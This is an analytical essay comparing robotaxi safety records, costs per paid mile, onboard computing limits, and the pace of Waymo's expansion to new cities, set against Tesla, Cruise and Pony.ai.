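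Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, but its figure would still be about 4.6 without it. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of roads. Teoh and colleagues counted human driving across the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method.

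In San Francisco, at least, the independent study probably compared Waymo with people driving on easier roads, and Waymo still did better. But neither method compares Waymo and human drivers under exactly the same conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers'. Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

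### Empty cars and avoided injuries

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi often doesn't. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

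A crash is less likely to cause an injury when the car is empty, but Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers. If Waymo's empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, its injury rate would be nearly 40% higher, at about 0.93 per million miles, which is still 75% below the human rate. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

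Miles driven without passengers are a bigger problem for another of Waymo's claims. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, because human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271 million miles. But without Waymo, people wouldn't have driven all those miles. In California, Waymo's cars carried riders for about 52% of their miles in the third quarter of 2026. If that share applied to all 271 million miles, and the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, they would have had about 530 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180, so the number avoided would be about 350. It would be higher if the passengers had taken ordinary taxis, which also drive some miles empty.

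### Why 6.0 can be better than 3.77

California's utilities regulator counts every contact, however minor. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. Waymo's rate is not comparable to the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, because the Waymo figure includes scrapes that a human driver would never report. No count of every contact exists for human drivers. In Waymo's reports to NHTSA, 41% of collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

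We can still compare California's count with earlier quarters. Hubbard reports that collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter, even though the cars drove 18% farther, and that the collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters published in this format. Collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so the extra empty miles don't explain all of the improvement.

Tesla's critics have made this kind of mistake too. In February 2026 EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* compared Tesla's crashes with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla's crash rate look about nine times higher. But the human figure counts each crash once, even when it involves several vehicles. Correcting for that reduces the gap to about five times, and including crashes that people don't report would reduce it further. Even so, the early record was poor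 for cars with safety monitors on board. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from Tesla's own filings.

### Tesla's first safety report

In July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without a monitor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That distance is too short to show much. At Waymo's estimate of the human rate in Austin, an average driver would be expected to have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, with about a 30% chance of having none.

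Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October, is stronger evidence. The fleet had driven about 3.1 million miles in seven cities by 18 October, according to DoNews' AI-written news item *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, average human drivers would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. It would also follow, with 95% confidence, that the robotaxis' injury crash rate is no more than a third of the human rate.

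That conclusion holds only if the software did the driving alone. DoNews doesn't say how many of the miles had a monitor on board, and its total includes California, where Tesla has no driverless service. The only clear figure is 608,130 miles driven in Dallas without a monitor. At the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers, that distance would produce fewer than two injury crashes.

The Dallas figure starts in January, the month Tesla first removed monitors. If the fleet total also starts then, it leaves out the service's first seven months. EVXL reports that five months after a July 2025 crash, Tesla added that someone had been injured and gone to hospital.

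Outsiders also can't check Tesla as they have checked Waymo. In February Tesla was withholding all its crash descriptions in the federal database as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro were publishing theirs. Without the descriptions, nobody could repeat the IIHS study for Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from NHTSA's latest data that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its miles, and counts five interventions by remote operators. If so, Tesla's robotaxis are getting less safe, but their crash rate could still be lower than that of human drivers.

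### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

A Level 4 car should usually pull over after a collision. In this case, doing so probably made the woman's injuries worse, because the software didn't recognise that she was under the car. A human driver might have hit her too, but would probably have got out to look before moving.

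Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing it of withholding information, and Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the service.

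*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed considerably more often per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Both companies ran Level 4 cars in the same city, so anyone claiming that driverless cars are safer than human drivers needs to say which company's cars they mean.

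Cruise's case is also relevant to whether we can trust companies to report their own crashes. Cruise left out the most damaging fact about a crash, but regulators found out within weeks, and the company lost its permits. That gives Waymo a strong reason not to do the same, especially with serious crashes, which are harder to hide than minor ones because they usually involve police and witnesses.

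### Failures that crash rates miss

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. In autumn 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymos had illegally passed its buses about twenty times since the start of the school year. NHTSA opened an investigation and asked Waymo for details. In December Waymo recalled its driverless fleet over the fault. None of the Austin incidents injured a child, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate.

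When a driverless car blocks an ambulance or a fire engine, it doesn't count as a crash, even if a patient dies because help comes late. San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 incidents of driverless cars getting in its way in the first eight months of 2023. Robotaxis affected the department's work again during the power cut of December 2025.

Human drivers also pass school buses and block fire engines, but no one has a good estimate of how often they do so per mile, so we don't know whether they do either less often than self-driving cars. However, most human drivers will move if a firefighter shouts at them to.

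A Waymo recall usually means sending new software to every car. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a careful company may recall its cars more readily than a careless one. The reasons for the recalls are more useful, and several involve the same error in different cars. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. This led to the February 2024 recall.

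Two human drivers could misjudge the same truck, but the city's other drivers wouldn't all share their error, as cars running the same software might. The confidence intervals in crash studies assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for everyday collisions. They don't allow for a faulty update or an unfamiliar hazard that causes hundreds of crashes in one day, which could happen even to a fleet with an excellent record.

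Waymo's cars share software, so an error can affect all of them, but corrections spread the same way. After one car makes a mistake, the company can fix every car within days, while each new human driver has to learn separately to stop for school buses. This advantage depends on the fix working, and Austin's school district said that Waymos kept passing its buses after the company had updated the software.

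### How far "safer than people" goes

Eric Teoh, the lead author of the IIHS study, told Claims Journal that it was fair to say Waymos have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate" (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The evidence supports this, and Waymo passes the third test of "solved", failing less often than people, for injury crashes on ordinary streets in its five largest established areas.

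The result doesn't cover freeways, which the human benchmark excludes, and it may not hold in the roughly ten metropolitan areas Waymo has added since. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's record gives some reason to expect good results in a similar city, but much less in one with heavy snow, because none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

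The evidence on deaths is also thin. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations suggest Waymo's software can avoid the mistakes people make, but they can't show whether it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

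Some critics think the average human driver is too easy to beat. Streetsblog (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. But the chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a terrible human record (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

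The right standard depends on what the robotaxi replaces. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare Waymo with all the drivers on its roads, including drunk drivers. A passenger who could get a lift from a careful friend needs a stricter comparison, with careful drivers. Swiss Re's claims data provide only part of that comparison. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. But nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate or tell the passenger which ride is safer.

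## The cost of hardware and operation

A car that drives itself safely can still lose money on every ride. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a paper on the rules for Uber and Lyft, put the cost of a New York driver and car at $27.86 an hour, or about $55,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. At the time, the start-up Drive.ai was charging $14,000 a month for one self-driving vehicle, or $168,000 a year. A customer would have had to use it for more than 16 hours a day, every day of the year, to pay less per hour than the cost of a human driver and car.

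Robotaxis have become much cheaper since then. The fifth test of "solved" is whether they cost less than a human driver, and the answer now depends on which costs we count.

### What a robotaxi carries

Waymo (2024) reports that its newest system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones for detecting sirens. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. The car also needs powerful computers. Its steering and brakes need backups because nobody on board can take over if the main system fails.

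Waymo uses several kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions. A camera can read a road sign or the colour of a traffic light, but it needs light and a clean lens. A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and it can locate a pedestrian or an opening car door to within centimetres. Radar shows less detail but measures speed directly and works better in rain and snow. Waymo (2026) says that when something limits a camera's view, the lidar and radar still track what is there.

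Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Elon Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so cars can drive with cameras, and that when sensors give conflicting readings, the software has to guess which one is right. In 2019 he called lidar a "fool's errand" and an unnecessary expense. It is still disputed whether cameras alone are enough to drive everywhere, but expense is a much weaker argument against lidar than it was.

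### How far prices have fallen

Google's early self-driving cars carried a spinning lidar on the roof that cost about $75,000. In January 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had cut the cost by 90% by making its own. In late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said its next lidar for ordinary cars would sell for less than $200.

That is a fall of more than 99%, though the cheaper unit scans in only one direction, not all the way round like the old one. Waymo doesn't publish the cost of its own lidars, but it says they have benefited from the same fall in prices, as carmakers have begun to put lidar in consumer cars.

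The cost of a whole vehicle is harder to establish, because companies publish target costs more readily than actual ones. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) puts the cost of each of Waymo's older Jaguar I-PACEs at $150,000 to $200,000, including equipment. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the newer Ojai van costs about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investor research report, gives $28,000 to $30,000 for Baidu's purpose-built taxi, the RT6. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, expects its 2027 model to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $33,000), including the battery and driving equipment, according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

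| Vehicle | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation (Jaguar I-PACE) | $150,000–200,000 | Outside estimate |
| Waymo, sixth generation (Ojai) | About $125,000 | Outside estimate |
| Baidu RT6 | $28,000–30,000 | Outside estimate |
| Pony.ai, 2027 model | Below $33,000 | Company target |
| Tesla Cybercab | Below $30,000 | Company target, which Musk gave in October 2024 |

The estimate for the Ojai is higher than the combined price of its parts. The Next Web reports about $38,000 for the van that Zeekr builds and less than $20,000 for Waymo's driving equipment, a total of at most $58,000. Import duty adds perhaps $10,000 to $25,000. That leaves at least $40,000 of the estimate unexplained. It may be the cost of fitting the equipment in Arizona, or one of the figures may be wrong. The $20,000 is also a target, as Electrek points out, and Waymo hasn't reported paying it.

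### A worked cost per paid mile

No company publishes a full breakdown of what a robotaxi ride costs, but we can build a rough one for an American city. Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, so their fares also have to cover the cost of the empty miles. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars carried a rider for about 52% of their miles.

The calculation uses these inputs:

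- **Vehicle.** The Ojai costs $125,000 and lasts 300,000 miles. Pony.ai designs its current taxi for up to 600,000 km, or 373,000 miles, according to *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*, so 300,000 is a little cautious. At 55,000 miles a year, about what Waymo's cars drive now, the van would last five and a half years.
- **Charging.** *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025), a study of how to manage such fleets, assumes $0.39 per kilowatt-hour and a small Chevrolet with a range of 260 miles, which uses about 0.25 kilowatt-hours a mile. A larger van full of computers might use 0.4.
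- **Remote staff.** In February, Waymo had 70 assistants on duty while its fleet drove about 23,800 miles an hour. Suppose each costs $30 an hour, although those in the Philippines probably cost much less.
- **Cleaning and depot work.** Each visit to a depot involves cleaning and safety checks as well as charging, as *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) notes. Suppose this takes an hour of someone's time per car per day, also at $30.
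- **Insurance.** Pony.ai's premiums are about 40% of those for a taxi with a human driver, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If an American taxi costs $10,000 a year to insure, a robotaxi at the same ratio would cost $4,000.
- **Repairs and tyres.** Suppose 10 cents a mile.

| Cost | Per mile driven | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.42 | $0.81 |
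| Cleaning and depot work | $0.20 | $0.38 |
| Charging | $0.16 | $0.31 |
| Repairs and tyres | $0.10 | $0.19 |
| Remote staff | $0.09 | $0.17 |
| Insurance | $0.07 | $0.13 |
| Total (rounded) | $1.04 | $2.00 |

FutureSearch cites Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo costs about $1.40 a mile and Tesla $0.81, but doesn't say whether these include miles driven without passengers.

A human driver who costs $27.86 an hour, covers 15 miles in that hour and has a passenger for 52% of those miles costs $3.57 per paid mile. Human drivers probably drive fewer miles empty than that. With a passenger for 65% of the distance, the cost would be $2.86, still well above $2.00. The hourly figure is also several years old, and the cost has probably risen since. On direct costs alone, a robotaxi in an expensive American city may already be cheaper than a human driver.

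The vehicle is the largest single cost, but the share of paid miles matters about as much, because it affects every row of the table:

| Change to the example | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $2.00 |
| The vehicle costs $200,000, like the most expensive I-PACE | $2.48 |
| The vehicle costs half as much ($62,500) | $1.60 |
| Riders are aboard for 65% of miles, not 52% | $1.60 |
| Both of the last two | $1.28 |
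| The $125,000 vehicle lasts only 150,000 miles | $2.81 |
| The vehicle is free | $1.19 |

Halving the price of the vehicle cuts the cost of a paid mile by only a fifth. Waymo could get the same reduction by carrying riders on another 13% of its miles, which might take better dispatching software or lower fares. The cost also depends on how long the vehicles last, but there's little public evidence on this because few robotaxis have yet driven 300,000 miles.

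These figures leave out the large costs of research, head-office staff, new cities and the depots themselves. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave about 6.5 million rides in that time, so if the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be losing about $315 a ride, or $74 per paid mile. Some of the loss belongs to other businesses, but even if only half is Waymo's, that is about $37 per paid mile, compared with the 40 cents a mile saved by a cheaper van. Waymo can lower its research cost per mile only by giving many more rides or doing less research.

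### What operators say about profit per vehicle

Pony.ai has made the clearest claim to earn money on each car. In February 2026, its newest taxis in Shenzhen each took in an average of 338 yuan (about $48) a day from 23 orders, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. The company said this was enough to break even for the month, as it had in Guangzhou in late 2025.

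"Break even" here means that a car's income covers wear on the vehicle and its equipment, electricity, maintenance, remote help, insurance and ground crew, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen*. That income doesn't have to cover research, head office or the cost of opening in a new city.

Even so, $48 a day isn't much to cover those costs. A car that costs 230,000 yuan and lasts five years loses about $18 of its value each day, which leaves $30 for everything else. In the American example above, cleaning and depot work alone cost $30 a day. Pony.ai's result is plausible only because wages in Shenzhen are lower and the car is cheap, so it doesn't show that a robotaxi would break even at Shenzhen fares elsewhere. It also covers only one month, and the figures are the company's own.

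Pony.ai as a whole still loses a lot of money. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million, so it spent about $2.54 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was larger, at $136 million, mainly because investments it held fell in value, which is unrelated to its taxis.

Waymo doesn't publish its profit per vehicle. Sacra estimates that in established markets such as San Francisco, Waymo keeps about 63% of its revenue after paying the direct costs of rides. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. FutureSearch puts Waymo's ride revenue at roughly $130 million a quarter, or about $20 a ride, which is about $4.70 a mile at the average California ride length of 4.25 miles. If a paid mile costs Waymo $2.00, 57% of the fare is left. The Next Web's lower revenue estimate, $350 million a year, would leave only about 37%. On either estimate, a typical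 ride probably brings in more than its direct costs.

FutureSearch is too optimistic about how fast a cheaper vehicle would pay for itself. It assumes that a $125,000 robotaxi giving 30 trips a day pays for itself in a year, and concludes that the Ojai, at $32,000, would take three or four months. But the $32,000 covers only the van, without the sensors, computers or fitting. If Morgan Stanley is right that the finished vehicle costs $125,000, it would take a year at 30 trips a day, or 18 months at the 20 trips a day that FutureSearch says Waymo's cars actually make. That would still be a good return on a vehicle that lasts five years.

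### The computer in the car

A robotaxi has to make its driving decisions with the computer it carries. A person elsewhere can confirm whether a road is closed, but braking can't depend on a data centre, because mobile connections are sometimes slow or fail. The onboard computer therefore limits how large a neural network the car can run, and a company can't remove that limit just by spending more on training.

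The car's computer can't be made much more powerful, partly because of the electricity it would use. A data-centre server with eight high-end AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts. In a car that averages 15 mph, that is about 0.67 kilowatt-hours per mile, well over twice what the small Chevrolet needs to move. The car's range would fall from 260 miles to about 70. The car would also have to get rid of as much heat as several domestic heaters produce, and the server would cost more than the rest of the vehicle.

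Companies look for ways to reduce the cost of computing in the car. Waymo has moved some of the processing onto chips it designed itself. Pony.ai's latest taxi can perform 1,016 trillion operations a second on hardware built to automotive standards, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). A company can also train a very large network in a data centre and use it to train a smaller one that can run in the car, though the smaller network is usually less capable.

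Tesla has twice underestimated the computing power its cars would need to drive themselves. In October 2016 it announced that every car it was building had all the hardware necessary for full self-driving, at a level of safety well above a human driver's. Customers could pay for the software in advance. In 2019 Tesla introduced a more powerful computer, Hardware 3, and offered it to those customers as a free replacement. In 2023 it introduced a fourth generation, now called AI4. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would also have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of owners who had bought the software, and that this would be painful.

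Tesla's 2016 announcement was wrong about the computers, and the company had no good basis for making it. Nobody then had software that could drive a car unaided on ordinary roads, so nobody could have known how much computing such software would need. We should also be wary when a company says its next computer will be enough.

Tesla's AI4 chip has 16 gigabytes of memory, and Musk has said the next chip, AI5, will have about nine times as much. AI4's memory can hold at most eight billion network parameters if each takes two bytes, and that leaves no room for the camera images. Some of Tesla's supporters therefore argue that its slow progress up to 2025 wasn't a fair test of whether more data and larger networks could solve driving. They say the cars had plenty of data but too little memory to use what the network could have learned from it.

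Sceptics reply that Tesla didn't need to wait for a cheap chip to find out whether ten times the computing would be enough. It could have put $100,000 worth of computers in a few test cars, trained a larger network for them and shown the results to investors. It presumably also has early AI5 chips to experiment with. If the extra computing were enough, the sceptics argue, Tesla would already know and would have announced it. They add that a network ten times as large usually performs less than ten times as well, while Tesla may have needed to cut its failures a hundredfold or more.

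Training a special network for cars Tesla can't sell would be cheap compared with building the wrong chip, so the company's supporters have a weak case when they say it makes little sense. But the sceptics' argument is also weak, because a few excellent rides can't show that failures are rare enough. Tesla would have to run a fleet of expensive cars for millions of miles to learn that the larger network had solved the problem. The lack of an impressive demonstration is therefore only weak evidence that more computing wasn't enough.

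Tesla has since removed the safety monitors from its taxis in Texas and Florida, apparently without using its new AI5 chip, which Musk had said wouldn't be available in large numbers until 2027. So the chip wasn't necessary for a driverless service in chosen cities, though it may help elsewhere.

### Was Waymo small because it was uneconomical?

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that deployments of self-driving cars were "pretty minimal", and that Waymo had very few cars because, roughly speaking, "they're not economical". He meant both the running costs and the money needed to set up the whole operation.

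He was right that the deployments were small. Waymo had about 3,000 cars then. It has about 4,500 now and still does a tiny share of the country's driving. He was also right that the business as a whole lost money, and its losses have grown since.

It's less clear that the losses kept the fleet small, since investors and lenders provided Waymo with $21 billion in 2026. With that money, Waymo can afford the 16,000 or so extra cars it reportedly wants by the end of 2027. At $125,000 each, they would cost about $2 billion, roughly what the division loses in a quarter. If Waymo made a clear profit on each car, as the worked example suggests it might, buying more would reduce its losses.

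The arrival of the cheaper Ojai partly tests whether the price of the Jaguars was the main obstacle to expanding Waymo's fleet. If it was, the fleet should have grown faster once the Ojai was available. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service in August 2026. FutureSearch reports that observers counted about 950 more at Waymo's factory in Arizona that month. This is partly because California didn't approve the Ojai for paid service until 14 August. Waymo also stopped service in five cities in May because its cars kept driving into floodwater.

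So Waymo had cheaper vans available for a while and wasn't using them, which is hard to explain by price. This only partly tests Karpathy's explanation, because the Ojai has been in paid service for just four months. If the fleet is growing much faster by mid-2027, the case for his explanation will be stronger.

FutureSearch goes too far in the other direction when it argues that 200 million driverless miles have settled the question of technology and left only industrial problems such as supply and politics. It also asks whether Waymo's engineers can fix the behaviour behind three recalls while preparing for six new cities, which is a question about technology. Poor software also raises costs directly. When Waymo parks a $125,000 van because of a flood, the van earns nothing that day and still loses about $60 of its value.

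Alphabet gave up very little of Waymo in the 2026 investment round. The Next Web reports that Alphabet supplied roughly $13 billion of the $16 billion raised. Outsiders' $3 billion bought them less than 3% of a company valued at $126 billion. This counts against a related argument, that Alphabet would have kept the whole company if it believed Waymo had solved driving.

### Companies that gave up

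Sceptics also point to companies that abandoned their self-driving projects. Uber agreed in December 2020 to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in October 2022, and it closed. Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024, after about ten years of work and without offering any rides to the public.

These decisions are better evidence than the companies' forecasts, because they were expensive. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and that Ford would put its money into driver assistance instead. Four years later, neither Waymo nor Pony.ai is profitable as a company, so Farley has been right about profit so far.

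When a company quits developing self-driving cars, it shows that the company didn't expect to earn enough, soon enough, to justify the cost. The reason might be that driving is too hard, that a rival is ahead, or that the company needs the money for something else. Uber quit while it was losing money heavily during the pandemic, and one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It also didn't need to build the technology to profit from it. People in Austin and Atlanta now use Uber's app to book Waymo's cars.

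Uber and Argo had both stopped developing self-driving cars by the end of 2022, before Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 to half a million. That growth couldn't have happened if driving had been beyond every company's reach. Aurora, which took over Uber's engineers, switched from taxis to freight. Some people counted that as another failure, but Aurora now runs driverless lorries.

We should also expect most companies to fail in a business that needs billions of dollars before it earns anything and has room for only a few winners. A list of exits leaves out the companies that stayed, including Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and Zoox. The exits do show that the work took longer and cost more than well-funded companies had planned.

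### When cheaper hardware makes a service possible

Where self-driving software already works but fares are low, the price of the car can determine whether a taxi service is a viable business. In Shenzhen, Pony.ai's taxis earned $48 a day each. A $125,000 van that lasts five years loses about $68 of its value every day, so it would lose money there even before charging costs. A $33,000 car with the same lifespan loses about $18 a day and could be profitable.

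Waymo already had a service in San Francisco using expensive Jaguars, which could probably cover their direct costs because passengers there pay several dollars a mile. A cheaper van makes that service more profitable and lets Waymo consider cities with lower fares.

Cheaper hardware does very little to lower the cost per mile of a car that still needs an employee on board. If a safety monitor costs $30 an hour and the car covers about eight paid miles an hour, the monitor adds almost $4 per paid mile. That is nearly ten times what the operator would save per mile by halving the price of the vehicle. Only better software can remove this cost. Waymo's history fits this. It had cut the cost of its lidar tenfold by 2017, but three years later it still had only about 600 cars.

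## From chosen cities to driving anywhere

A safe, cheap robotaxi is still useless to someone who lives outside its service area. A licensed driver can rent a car in a city they have never seen and drive off, but Waymo prepares each city for months before its cars carry the public there. The sixth test of "solved" is whether the cars work wherever people drive, and passing it depends on how much of that preparation Waymo can eventually skip.

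### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and the company opened the city in stages, as Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, describes:

1. The cars collect 3D data on the streets, from which Waymo builds a detailed map.
2. The software drives with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo compares its performance with a baseline, looks for local peculiarities and retrains the software if necessary.
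3. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel, either empty or carrying Waymo's employees.
4. Waymo invites people from a waiting list, and later lets anyone ride.

*No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reports that the first two stages took about ten months. The third took less than two months, and the first public riders got in on 2 September 2026. Waymo set its own boundary, which covers most of Denver. Waymo adds freeways later. When it opened Dallas to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the freeways there.

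Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", meaning an expectation that the car checks against what its sensors detect. A good prior lets the car concentrate on whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Sceptics often treat the map as the weak point, since nobody can map the whole world in such detail.

Mapping is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. The US has roughly four million miles of public road, which a hundred cars each mapping 150 miles a day could cover once in about nine months. Keeping the map current would take more work, but finding out what the software gets wrong in each new place is harder.

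### Is each new city faster?

If Waymo had to teach its software every city from scratch, the fifteenth city would take about as long as the second. The table shows how long Waymo ran its cars with nobody at the wheel before it offered driverless rides to the public.

| City | Nobody at the wheel | First public driverless riders | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
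| San Francisco | March 2022 | December 2022 | 9 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Late 2025 | February 2026 | About 3 months |
| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | July 2026 | September 2026 | Under 2 months |

The Phoenix date comes from Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*. It marks when driverless rides opened to everyone, although some invited testers had them earlier. The San Francisco dates come from Waymo's announcements of employee rides and public rides.

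The time has clearly fallen, and better software is probably part of the reason. Waymo's early system used many small AI models. The next one relied on larger models trained on data from across the US, according to *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026), a summary of an interview with the co-chief executive. Waymo said in 2025 that the local quirks it has to correct for were "becoming fewer with every city".

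According to the same summary, Waymo once took eight years to open four cities and has since opened four in one day. This is weaker evidence, because a company with enough staff can prepare four cities at the same time without preparing any of them faster.

The table may exaggerate the improvement too. It leaves out the earlier stages, which are harder to date. Waymo began testing with drivers in San Diego in January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* (2026), so the whole process took eight months there, compared with twelve in Denver. But *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, a report from November 2025, notes that Waymo had taken its cars to San Diego before. The law also affects the timing. California didn't approve paid rides in San Diego until mid-August, CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* reports, so the software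 may have been ready sooner.

Opening a city quickly also doesn't prove that the software was ready for it. SFist (2026) reports that the flood suspensions of May 2026 included Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, only three months after the first public rides there. Heavy rain is common in Houston, and months of testing hadn't made the cars safe in it. A fairer measure of generalisation would count the serious faults a company discovers in each city after opening there, but no company publishes that count.

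### Snow and ice

Most of Waymo's cities are warm, so its expansion has provided little evidence of how well its cars drive in winter. Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow.

Snow hides lane markings, changes the shape of familiar objects and can cover the sensors. Video Highlight's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a set of notes on the same interview, lists sensor cleaning and control on slippery roads among the things Waymo has to get right. More training data would help with recognising a snow-covered car, but it won't clear snow off the sensors. Experts in Hughes's (2026) *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* think the problems can be overcome with more data and time.

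Waymo began driverless testing in downtown Detroit in October 2026, after several winters of practice in Michigan (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Denver now faces its first winter with public riders. In Toronto, Waymo is aiming for its first riders in 2028, so it expects to need more than a year there. Canadian rules may account for some of that time, but the schedule suggests that the time per city could rise again when a city is unlike the earlier ones.

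### Freeways

Freeways were the easy part of the 1995 drive across America, when a human was ready to take over. They are harder for a car with nobody on board, because it may have nowhere safe to stop and a mistake at 65 mph can be fatal.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them on 21 May 2026. Its cars could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026), which covered 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Better recognition of traffic cones would fix only part of the problem, because a car that gives too much priority to other hazards may detect the cones and still drive past them.

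Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow. By 17 November, Waymo had suspended freeway rides again nationwide after its cars entered more closed lanes. Whatever Waymo changed during the first pause of more than two months hadn't solved the problem. Roadworks are common enough that anyone who commutes by freeway meets them several times a year.

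### Country roads and weak signals

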